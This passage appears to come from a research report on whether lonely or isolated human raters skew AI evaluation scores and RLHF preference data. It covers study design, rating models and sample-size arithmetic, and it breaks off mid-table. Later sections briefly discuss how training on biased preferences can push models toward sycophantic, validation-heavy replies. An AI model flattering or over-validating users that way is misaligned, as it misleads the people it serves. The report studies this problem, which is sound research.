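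| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | More emotional isolation after greater use | No later change in broader social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Lower well-being with sustained use | Less in-person contact with sustained use |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because a chat could make someone feel better that evening and still reduce their time with other people over several months. The evidence for short-term relief is much stronger, because De Freitas randomly assigned people to chatbots, while the yearlong studies only observed what people did. Short-term relief is also the more immediate problem for an evaluator, because it appears within a single rating session.

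Few raters will be new to AI. Almost half of Fang's participants already used ChatGPT in text at least a few times a week. Surveying raters before the session keeps that session from affecting their answers, but the previous year's conversations with AI may still affect them. The question about past chatbot use at least lets the evaluator compare raters with similar habits.

### Loneliness among paid raters

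Many annotators work at home without colleagues, but they aren't necessarily isolated, since they may spend every evening with family. In *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), crowdworkers tended to agree that they needed connections with fellow workers (3.58 out of 5), partly to clarify instructions, and described feeling alienated from one another. Those answers don't show whether they had friends. An evaluator should introduce the survey by asking raters to think about their whole lives, not just their work.

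No published study seems to have compared annotators' loneliness directly with the general public's. The closest evidence is *Über-Alienated*, in which Glavin, Bierman and Schieman analysed two Canadian surveys of about 2,460 workers each, from September 2019 and March 2020. People who worked through online platforms were lonelier than other workers. But platform work includes driving for Uber as well as labelling data, and the link with loneliness was weaker for online crowdwork than for driving.

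Careless answers can make a pool of raters look lonelier than it is. The Association for Psychological Science's *MTurk Workers Are More Depressed* describes a similar problem with depression. Up to 11% of MTurk workers may meet the criteria for major depression, compared with 3% to 7% of the public, but low-quality responses and demographic differences inflate the gap.

The same carelessness could create a false link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. Suppose attentive raters average 4.5 on the three-item loneliness scale, with a standard deviation of 1.7. They give a chatbot's capacity to feel an average rating of 2.3 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.25, and the two scores are unrelated. If another 10% of raters click at random, they will average about 6 on loneliness and 4 on the chatbot's capacity to feel, so they will look lonelier and more inclined to humanise the chatbot.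 Across the whole pool, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.1, as large as the one between loneliness and mind perception in Lai's survey of Chinese students. Evaluators should therefore include a few attention checks and decide in advance whom to exclude.

After removing careless raters, an evaluator can calculate how much lonelier the pool is than the public:

difference = (pool average − public average) / public standard deviation

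If the pool averaged 5.2 and a national survey found an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.7, the difference would be about 0.4 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.15 between loneliness and ratings, that difference would raise the average rating by only 0.06 standard deviations. The comparison works only if both surveys used the same answer options. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* uses a Japanese version of the three-item scale with four options per question, so its maximum score is 12 instead of 9.

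### Consent and privacy

Raters may reasonably worry that they will lose work if they admit to being lonely. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites a finding that 94% of crowdworkers have had work rejected or gone unpaid, and describes how much power requesters hold over them. A rater who suspects that the survey affects their pay may give whatever answer seems safest.

The survey should therefore have its own consent form and a "prefer not to say" option for every question, and raters should receive the same pay whether or not they answer. The evaluator should store the answers under random codes, in a file that nobody who approves payments or scores the raters' work can open. *Loneliness in Young Adult Workers* took a similar approach, recruiting through Prolific, identifying people only by their Prolific IDs, and keeping the study separate from any employer because the questions were sensitive.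 This separation is harder with a small in-house team, where a manager might recognise someone from their age and living situation. In that case, an outside researcher could run the survey and report only group results.

Loneliness scores can also reveal something about a person's health, since lonelier people tend to be more depressed, as Lai's students were. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give health data extra protection, and it is safest to treat loneliness scores the same way. An evaluator who publishes ratings should not attach individual loneliness scores to chat transcripts, which often contain enough personal detail to identify someone.

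DeepMind researchers have already surveyed raters' well-being. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), they asked raters how exposure to harmful text affected them. Raters reported a worse effect than from similar work in only 12 of 533 completed surveys. These surveys were meant to protect the raters, but a loneliness survey mainly benefits the evaluator, which is another reason to make it optional.

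### Keeping the questions from changing the ratings

Questions about loneliness may change the ratings that follow. In Bartz's experiment, people who spent a few minutes thinking about a close relationship saw gadgets as less human. The Lubben questions could have a similar effect, since they ask people to count the friends they can confide in. They would remind raters of the friends they have or lack, which could exaggerate the difference between isolated raters' scores and everyone else's.

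De Freitas's team tested part of this concern by repeating their experiment with 713 people and asking about loneliness only after the chat. Companion users were again less lonely afterward than users of the limited chatbot (25.6 versus 36.9), so asking about loneliness before the chat had not created that difference. But the team also dropped the questions about feeling heard and the chatbot's performance, so we can't tell from this experiment whether asking about loneliness changes people's opinion of an AI.

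Leaving about a week between the survey and the rating session should reduce the risk. No study has established the ideal gap, but a week gives raters time to stop thinking about the questions, and the retest correlations suggest that loneliness scores are fairly stable over that time. Few raters should drop out in a week. Over seven days, De Freitas lost 14% of the group that only reported their loneliness, so an evaluator who needs 500 raters should survey about 580. Many more would drop out over a much longer gap, since 63% of Zhang's participants did not return after a year, mostly because they had left Prolific. Those who did return had started with lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. The evaluator should check whether lonelier raters are more or less likely to come back.

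The desire-to-connect statements can't come a week early, because they ask what a person wants right now. Raters should answer them at the start of the session, mixed with questions about tiredness, hunger and mood so that loneliness doesn't stand out. The evaluator can run a pilot to see whether they still affect ratings, by randomly giving the statements to half the raters and leaving them out for the rest. With 250 people in each half, the pilot would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of

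2.80 × √(2/250) ≈ 0.25 standard deviations

in the average rating. It could still miss a smaller shift, or one that affects only lonely raters.

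## Testing whether isolation shifts ratings away from the truth

To tell whether lonelier raters score an AI too high or just higher than other people do, an evaluator needs to measure raters' loneliness and have the same raters judge anchor items, which are answers already known to be right or wrong. No published study seems to have combined anchor items with a loneliness scale. An evaluation team could run such a study online with about 620 raters, using methods that researchers have already tried separately.

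### Building the anchor items

The closest published design is in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Each participant read 40 questions with an AI's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

The new study could also use 40 questions. For each one, the team would collect a right and a wrong answer from a current AI, and the same from people. They would write each answer in both a plain and a warm style, making eight versions per question. Each rater would see every question once, with five questions in each version, and different raters would see different versions of the same question.

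Suppose a question asks whether boiling tap water removes nitrates. It doesn't, and boiling concentrates them as water evaporates. A plain wrong answer might say that boiling removes them, while the warm version would say the same after praising the person for looking after their family's health.

Wrong answers from a good AI are hard to find. Yazan and colleagues planned to take the questions for their warmth experiment from a public collection that earlier models had failed, but current models could answer most of them. The researchers therefore wrote five of their six questions themselves, choosing subjects on which online sources conflict. After the experiment, updated figures put Guyana ahead of Suriname in forest area per person, so an answer they had treated as correct was now wrong. The team testing isolation should recheck its answer key just before the raters start.

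The warm versions should be rewrites of the plain ones. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training reduces reliability, so a specially trained warm model's answers would differ in accuracy as well as tone. Yazan and colleagues avoided this by having their warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, adding a friendly opening and closing. But those additions make an answer longer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The plain versions therefore need neutral padding, such as a restatement of the question. People should write the warm versions of the human answers, because a chatbot's rewrite would no longer be human-written.

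Half the raters would see a truthful label showing whether an AI or a person wrote each answer, and the other half would see no label, so that the team can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Earlier experiments disagree about whether people favour AI advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical advice and found that they judged it less reliable and less empathetic when told that AI was involved. Jones's advisers each made their own arguments, so the AI may have argued better, whereas Reis varied only the label.

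Raters shouldn't learn the correct answers until the end of the session, because feedback would change their opinions partway through. In Jones's experiments, people who received feedback took the AI's advice 67% of the time when the AI was always right and 21% of the time when it was always wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers can also make a well-informed rater seem to overrate an AI. A rater who knows that the AI usually gets 90% of such questions right may sensibly give high estimates, even though only half the answers shown are right. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions at several levels of difficulty, and their models, now outdated, got only 50% to 63% of them right. Some of the overconfidence they found may come from participants judging the models by their usual performance.

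To handle this, the team can first ask raters how many of 100 ordinary questions they expect the AI to get right, and compare their answers with the AI's measured accuracy on a random sample. The team should then tell raters that about half the answers in the session are wrong. The first question tests raters' general opinion of the AI, and the anchor items test how they judge particular answers. If the team also wants to know whether raters would use the AI, it should score that separately, because the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* relied most on the source they trusted less.

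### The rating-error model

The rating error for each answer is the rater's estimate minus the truth, which is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An estimate of 70% has an error of −30 if the answer is right and +70 if it is wrong. Over equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a rater's average error is their average estimate minus 50. The team can then fit this model:

rating error = general error + rater leniency + item effect + β × isolation + γ × isolation × warmth

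General error is the average error across all raters. Rater leniency is how much higher a person scores everything than their isolation would predict. The item effect is whatever makes one version of an answer seem more likely to be right than another, including the average effect of a warm style. Isolation is whichever part of social context the team is testing, measured in standard deviations from the average. Warmth is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a plain one. The remainder is random noise.

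β is the number of points by which the error rises with each standard deviation of isolation when the answer is plain. γ is the number of points to add when the answer is warm. If β is 2 and γ is 3, a rater one standard deviation lonelier than average gives estimates 2 points higher than average for plain answers and 5 points higher for warm ones. If β is zero and γ is 3, lonelier raters are generous only toward friendly answers, and their scores for a plain-spoken assistant need no correction.

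γ could also be negative. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people discussed a flood-barrier budget with an assistant that argued against expert advice, and a warm tone on its own made the assistant less persuasive. The team should therefore test for effects in both directions.

Loneliness is the obvious first choice for the isolation score, and the team should settle on it before seeing any data. The team can then repeat the analysis with the contact and desire-to-connect scores. Desire to connect is worth testing separately because Guingrich and Graziano found that it predicted anthropomorphism but loneliness did not.

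The analysis should also let the effect of warmth vary by rater. Otherwise it will treat one person's 20 warm ratings as if they came from 20 people, and the estimate of γ will look more precise than it is.

### Lenient raters who can still spot mistakes

A high average estimate doesn't mean that a rater is bad at telling right answers from wrong. Signal detection theory separates the two. The team counts any estimate above 50% as judging the answer right. The hit rate is the share of right answers that a rater judges right, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that they judge right. Discrimination is then

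d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the rater can't tell right answers from wrong at all.

| Rater | Right answers judged right | Wrong answers judged right | All answers judged right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 69% | 31% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 67% | 1.0 |
| Lenient and less discerning | 76% | 58% | 67% | 0.5 |

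Both lenient raters judge 67% of the answers right when only 50% are, so they overrate the set by the same amount. But the lenient rater with a d′ of 1.0 is as good as the balanced rater at telling right answers from wrong, and only differs in calling answers right on weaker evidence. An evaluator could correct for that by raising the cut-off. Changing the cut-off would not help with the less discerning rater, who missed differences between the answers that the others noticed.

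Yazan's results suggest that a warm style mainly makes people more lenient. It roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03) and had almost the same effect on their agreement with right answers (p = 0.057).

The team can test whether lonelier raters are less discerning by calculating d′ for each rater and correlating it with loneliness. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this method on people trying to tell AI chat partners from human ones, correlating each person's d′ with their personality and knowledge of AI.

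The questions can't be too hard, though. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a person gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Their participants scored only 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. That is a d′ of about 0.3, which leaves little room for lonelier raters to do worse than others. Some of the wrong answers should therefore contain mistakes that a careful reader could catch, such as a total that doesn't match the figures above it.

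### Whether the leniency is specific to AI

Raters judge human-written answers as well as AI answers so that we can distinguish people who rate everything generously from people who favor AI. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used a similar mix in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asking 300 people to judge doctors' answers alongside AI answers that physicians had checked for accuracy.

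Suppose raters who are one standard deviation lonelier than average give AI answers 4 extra points and human answers 3 extra points. Only 1 of the 4 extra points is then specific to AI. The other 3 would still raise the AI's absolute score, but would cancel out if the evaluator compared it with a human's score.

| Where lonelier raters give higher estimates | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| AI and human answers alike | They are generous toward everything |
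| AI answers, but only with labels | They favour AI as such |
| AI answers, with or without labels | They respond to something in the AI's writing |

Raters who see no labels may still guess which answers the AI wrote, so the team should ask for their guesses at the end. If lonelier raters favour the answers they think the AI wrote, including those that people actually wrote, the explanation is again a preference for AI itself.

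### Whether both groups use the scale alike

Two people with the same opinion of an answer may rate it differently, one at 80% and the other at 65%. Measurement invariance means that people with the same opinion give the same score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, lonely raters might appear to think more highly of an AI than other raters do, when they only use higher numbers.

Many-facet Rasch models estimate how severe each rater is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write the model as

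log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

where P_k is the probability that a rater chooses category k and P_(k−1) is the probability of the category just below it. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the question being asked, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is how hard it is to reach category k from the one below. The model needs ordered categories, so the team would group the percentage estimates into perhaps five bands.

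Suppose θ is 1 and both δ and τ_k are 0. When choosing between the two neighbouring categories, a rater with a severity of 0 has a 73% chance of picking the higher one (odds of e¹ ≈ 2.7). A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has an 82% chance (odds of about 4.5).

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied such a model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries. Some raters were consistently lenient or severe, and adjusting for this changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. The method works only if raters share enough items to link their scores. The proposed study should meet this requirement because everyone answers the same 40 questions and many raters see each version.

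Individual raters in that study were also more severe toward some systems than others. This uneven severity is called differential rater functioning, whether it occurs in one rater or a whole group. Sachdeva and Boudol tested for it in nine AI models that rated hate speech. They compared each model's estimated severity when the questions were in their normal order and when they were reversed. They also added an interaction term to measure how much a model's severity changed with the group that a comment attacked.

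The same tests work for human raters. The team could estimate how severely lonely raters and other raters judge warm and plain answers. If the lonely raters are more lenient by the same amount toward both, a single adjustment would put the groups on the same scale. If they are more lenient only toward warm answers, that is differential rater functioning, and it should also show up as a positive γ. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common versions of the model assume severity doesn't depend on the order in which a person rates answers. Since raters may get tired or more suspicious as they go, the team should randomise the order and check whether the severity estimates drift.

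A Rasch model can't show whether a lenient group thinks better of the answers or just chooses higher numbers. Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of a fixed case that everyone rates on the same scale, can help. A vignette might say that a weather forecaster was right on 14 of the last 20 days, and ask for the chance that tomorrow's forecast will be right. The obvious answer is 70%. If lonelier raters average 75% and others 71%, about 4 points of any gap on the anchor items probably come from how the groups use percentages. This assumes that both groups understand the vignette the same way, and that each group uses the scale for it as they do for the AI's answers. A forecaster is a better subject than a chatbot because raters' feelings about AI are less likely to affect the result.

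### Partial checks on empathy

Ratings of felt empathy can't be checked against a correct answer, so the team can check only some of what an empathic reply should get right. The people who wrote the original messages can say whether each reply described their situation correctly and identified the right emotion. Two weeks later, they can say whether they tried the advice and whether the problem has improved. If the team randomly assigns each writer a reply, it can test whether the replies lonely raters preferred helped people as much as those other raters preferred.

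The messages should cover a range of subjects. *Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2025) found that people's empathy for a storyteller depended heavily on how vivid the story was and whether they had been through something similar. Lonely raters may therefore react more strongly to a message about having no friends than to one about a lost job, whatever the reply says. An AI judge can't readily replace an answer key. When GPT-4o, an older model, rated the same stories, its overall empathy scores correlated only 0.25 with people's.

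Raters should see only the AI's final reply, not its displayed "thinking". In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) generated a chatbot's suggestions in the same way for everyone but varied the reflections shown before them. Reflections about emotional support made the chatbot seem warmer and more empathic, while reflections about expertise made it seem more competent.

### Other differences between lonely raters and everyone else

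Even a clear β wouldn't show that loneliness caused the error, because something else could affect both loneliness and ratings. The analysis should adjust for such confounders. But adjusting for something that loneliness causes, and that then changes the ratings, would remove part of the effect the team wants to measure.

| Characteristic | How it might create a link | Might loneliness also cause it? |
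|---|---|---|
| Age | Older people may have lost friends and have less experience with AI | No |
| Disability | It can make going out harder and AI more useful | Partly, if long isolation harms health |
| Income | Low income can limit both social life and access to the best AI | Partly, if people with few contacts hear of fewer jobs |
| Prior AI use | Heavy use may replace time with people and change opinions of AI | Yes, if lonely people turn to chatbots |
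| Depression | It can make people withdraw and change how they judge things | Yes |

The team should report β without any adjustment, then adjusted for age, disability and income, and then adjusted for AI use and depression as well. A large change at the last step would suggest that AI use or depression is involved, but would not show whether it is a cause or a result of loneliness. The choice of adjustments can matter, since adjusting for depression reversed the small link between loneliness and mind perception among Lai's students.

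Prior AI use could raise or lower ratings. In Yazan's experiment, people who used chatbots more often trusted them more (r = 0.33). In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, trust was slightly higher among people who had never used a chatbot for that purpose. Trust in that study was not associated with age or gender, so age may be a weak confounder.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a lonelier pool of raters gives less accurate scores can use the unadjusted β, because the scores are off by the same amount whatever the cause. The cause matters more when choosing which characteristics to reweight them by.

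### How many raters the study needs

The number of raters needed to detect a correlation r, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, is about

n = (2.80 / atanh(r))² + 3

This is the earlier formula for the gadget studies, rearranged to give the sample size. For a correlation of 0.20, it gives 194 people, close to the 193 that Colombatto and colleagues calculated for their study of trust in ChatGPT. For a correlation of 0.15, it gives 347.

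That figure assumes perfect measurement. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation that the team will observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the loneliness scale has a reliability of 0.8 and raters' average errors have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.15 will appear as 0.15 × √0.56 ≈ 0.11. The team then needs about 620 raters to detect it.

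Collecting more ratings from each person helps only up to a point. If 100 people each rate 40 answers, the team has 4,000 ratings but still only 100 loneliness scores. The extra ratings make each person's average error more reliable, but they don't add lonely people to the sample. The table assumes 40 ratings per person give a reliability of 0.7.

| Ratings per person | Reliability of average error | Observed correlation | Raters needed |
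|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.10 | about 810 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.11 | about 620 |
| 80 | 0.82 | 0.12 | about 530 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.13 | about 430 |

Steyvers and colleagues paid participants $5 each to give 40 probability estimates. At that rate, 620 raters would cost $3,100, not including platform fees or the earlier loneliness survey.

γ needs a larger sample, because it depends on the difference between each rater's warm and plain scores, and differences are usually less reliable than averages. If the reliability of that difference were only 0.3, a true correlation of 0.15 would require about 1,450 raters. A team that can afford only 620 should make β its main test and treat γ and the comparison between AI and human answers as exploratory.

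A correlation of 0.15 may also be too high, since it is based on studies of human-likeness. If loneliness affects competence ratings only by making an AI seem more humanlike, the best estimate from the cross-national chatbot experiment is a correlation of no more than about 0.05. Detecting that would take about 5,600 raters at the same reliabilities. Most evaluators don't need to detect an effect that small, but they do need to know whether they can ignore it.

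### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An equivalence test can support the claim that any effect is too small to matter, which a non-significant result alone cannot do. Before collecting data, the team sets limits at the largest β it would ignore in either direction. If the 90% interval for β then lies entirely within those limits, the team can conclude that there is no important effect. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether β is below the upper limit, and the other tests whether it is above the lower limit.

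The limits on β should depend on the decision the scores will inform. Suppose a 1-point error in the AI's average score wouldn't change any decision, and the raters are half a standard deviation lonelier than the public. A β of 2 would shift the average by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, so the limits are −2 and 2. If raters' average errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of β is about 15/√n.

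| Raters | Estimated β | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | −2.0 to 3.0 | No | Inconclusive |
| 620 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | No important effect |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | A real effect, but too small to matter |

The estimate is the same with 100 raters as with 620, and it is not statistically significant in either study, but only the larger study justifies ignoring loneliness. If β were really zero, a study of 620 raters would have about a 90% chance of showing that loneliness can be ignored. With limits of −1 and 1, it would have almost no chance, and the team would need about 1,930 raters for an 80% chance.

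β covers only plain answers, so the team should run the same test on β + γ, which is the effect of loneliness on ratings of warm ones. An evaluator of a companion chatbot would care mostly about that result.

Bayes factors can also provide evidence against an effect. Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who thought ChatGPT more conscious were more likely to take its advice, and got a Bayes factor of 0.02. Their data were therefore about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. But a Bayes factor depends partly on which correlations the researchers considered plausible beforehand, and it doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to change a decision. An equivalence test with a limit set in rating points can check this directly.

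## Checking whether isolation changes preference data and reward models

Anchor items can show that a rater's estimates are too high, but developers often train AI systems on pairwise preferences instead. General goodwill toward AI cancels out when a rater compares two AI responses, so an evaluator has to test whether isolated raters favour a particular kind of response.

### Why general goodwill cancels

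Developers commonly analyse such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives every response a score, r, and sets the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time. The difference in scores is also the log-odds of A winning, meaning the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

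Suppose a lonely rater thinks better of anything an AI writes, and so adds the same amount, c, to both scores:

σ((r_A + c) − (r_B + c)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The constant c cancels, however large it is. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that raters' choices determine a reward model's scores only up to an added constant. Lonely raters might therefore give an assistant 6 out of 7 where others would give it 5, and still produce the same preference data.

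A liking for some feature of the responses does not cancel. If w is how warm a response is, and b is how much extra credit a rater gives for warmth, the chance that A wins becomes

σ(r_A − r_B + b × (w_A − w_B))

The extra term disappears only when the two responses are equally warm. The same is true for agreement with the user, or anything else that lonely raters might like more than other raters do.

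The cancellation also depends on how the evaluator collects choices. If the form has a "neither is acceptable" button, a generous rater will press it less often. If lonely raters were also less sensitive to differences in quality, their choices would be closer to chance. With half the usual sensitivity, they would choose a response 62% of the time when other raters would choose it 73% of the time. That would make the preference data less informative, but it wouldn't favour any kind of response.

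### When the AI competes with a person

If one of the two responses comes from a person, a rater with general goodwill toward AI adds c to only one score:

σ(r_AI + c − r_human)

If the two responses were equally good and c were 0.3, the AI would win 57% of comparisons, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the AI was better.

An experiment on emotional support suggests that people's attitude to the source can affect whether they rate AI above a human. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI. They then randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner and told them which it was. After a five-minute text chat, participants rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had originally chosen the AI. These were ratings, not pairwise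 choices, and people who choose an AI may want a different kind of support. But if lonely raters were more likely to prefer AI as a source, that preference would affect labelled comparisons between AI and human responses, but not comparisons between two AI responses.

Hiding the source of an answer removes the problem unless raters guess the source. In a test reported in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators recruited from a university saw unlabeled pairs of answers to a question, one by an AI and one by a real user of a discussion platform, in random order. They said which answer looked more like a real user's and, separately, which they would rather endorse. Adding a loneliness scale to this test would show whether lonelier raters prefer the answer they think is the AI's. However, both questions were on one page, so thinking about the source may have influenced the annotators' preferences.

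### A taste for warmth in a mixed pool

To see how a bias toward a feature could change preference data, suppose raters compare an accurate response with a warmer but less accurate one. Lonely raters favour the warm response by 0.4 on the log-odds scale, so they choose it 60% of the time. Other raters favour the accurate response by 0.4, so they choose the warm one 40% of the time. If 20% of raters are lonely, the warm response wins

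0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 44%

of comparisons. If 60% are lonely, it wins 52%.

| Share of raters who are lonely | Comparisons the warm response wins | Warm response's score minus accurate response's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.40 |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 52% | +0.08 |

The last column is the difference a reward model would learn from each pool. With 60% lonely raters, it would score the warm response higher. With 50%, it would score the two responses equally, even though every rater leans toward one of them.

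These shares and effects are invented. No study has measured how strongly lonely raters trade accuracy for warmth, and the assumed difference of 0.8 between the two groups is large. If lonely raters instead favoured the accurate response by 0.3, only slightly less than everyone else, the warm response would win 41% of comparisons in the first pool and 42% in the second, so the accurate response would win overall in both.

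A preference for warmth is not always a mistake, either. If someone asks for comfort after a funeral, the warmer response may be better.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why some of annotators' individual quirks would not average out over a large dataset. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training that uses preference data.) The paper focuses on the strain on annotators who read violent or distressing material for hours, often with low pay and little support. This strain may change which responses they prefer.

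They extend the Bradley–Terry model by letting each response's score depend on the rater's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r_A(s) − r_B(s))

A reward model never sees the states. It learns from the average over whatever states the raters were in. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing A by δ, the average becomes

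p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the chance without any altered states. In one of their illustrations, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, so a response that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%.

Collecting more labels makes this figure more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 50%, because labelers' biases average out only when they point in different directions. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the shift. With 10,000, the standard error is half a point, but the developer's estimate would still be wrong.

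Raters who share working conditions may also make similar errors, so their labels contain less information. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

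The same arithmetic applies if the altered state is loneliness. In the warmth example, f is the share of lonely raters and δ is about 0.20, the gap between 60% and 40%. But the paper offers a hypothesis about strain and has no data from raters. Its evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the researchers say there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses. The paper also concerns temporary states, so its framework fits a desire to connect better than lasting loneliness.

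Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will reward immediate acknowledgement of feelings, unconditional validation and a delay before any practical advice. They make five predictions, and the pilot study they propose can test only some of them.

| Prediction | Can the pilot test it? |
|---|---|
| The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer validating responses | No, it needs companies' private records on individual raters |
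| Models trained on such preferences validate most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral ones | Partly, within each model |
| Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on trauma prompts | No, it needs models with known differences in their raters |
| Affected models validate distressed users more and redirect them less | Not fully, for the same reason |
| Affected models offer support on borderline safety prompts where others give stock refusals | Not fully, for the same reason |

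The pilot would use three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, saved after successive stages of training. Each would answer 200 prompts five times, giving 3,000 responses. The prompts fall equally into four groups: trauma, loneliness and attachment, neutral requests, and borderline safety cases. Software would then classify each sentence in the responses as validation, a question or redirection. One measure is (validations + 1) / (redirections + 1), so a response with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence, such as a suggested coping strategy, scores 5/2 = 2.5.

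A positive result would show that these measures can detect a change in style between stages of training. It couldn't show that strained people had caused the change, because GPT-4o, an AI model, rated the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu 3. The researchers say the pilot only validates the measuring instrument. The pilot also wouldn't test the effect of rater loneliness, because the loneliness prompts are about the user's loneliness, not the rater's.

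### What filtering inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the choice of raters can alter results. In *Position*, they argue that many recorded preferences don't reflect settled opinions. In PRISM, the preference dataset from 75 countries, they found that one person had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

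Ghafouri and colleagues also analyzed a second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The less consistent half of raters rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. They report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

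The appendix suggests a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters on 11. The headline figure of 18.7% apparently combines the two (28 of 150 prompts). If so, removing the inconsistent raters would have changed 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

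Even 11% matters when a panel has only five people. But the result isn't direct evidence about loneliness, which neither team measured. It also concerns absolute ratings, which depend on how severe or lenient raters are overall. If one group gives lower numbers to everything, many prompts will fall below 50, yet the group might still make the same pairwise choices as everyone else.

The inconsistency measure has a weakness too. Prompts on the same theme ranged from mild to clearly harmful, so a careful rater who told them apart would also give varied ratings. Someone who rated every prompt about self-harm at 90 would look very consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

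Filtering for consistency probably wouldn't remove a bias caused by loneliness, because a lonely rater who always picks the warmer response is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own checks, since two raters can each be consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so there is little reason to expect inconsistent raters to be the lonely ones.

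PluriHarms also gives a rough idea of how much raters' characteristics matter. In Li and colleagues' models, characteristics such as education, politics and experience of online toxicity explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Interactions between the two had small but significant effects. Loneliness may likewise have little effect on most comparisons but more on those about companionship or grief.

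### How training amplifies a small preference

A difference of a few percentage points in preference data can become much larger in the trained AI, because training repeatedly pushes the AI toward responses with higher scores. Shapira and colleagues analyse a standard method that rewards high scores and penalises the AI for moving too far from its original behaviour. For two kinds of response that differ by a fixed amount in score, their result reduces to

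new odds = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

where β is how hard training pushes for reward. Take an AI that originally gives the warm and the accurate response equally often, and train it on the two invented pools from the earlier example.

| Strength of training (β) | Warm responses, trained with 20% lonely raters | Warm responses, trained with 60% lonely raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
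| 1 | 44% | 52% |
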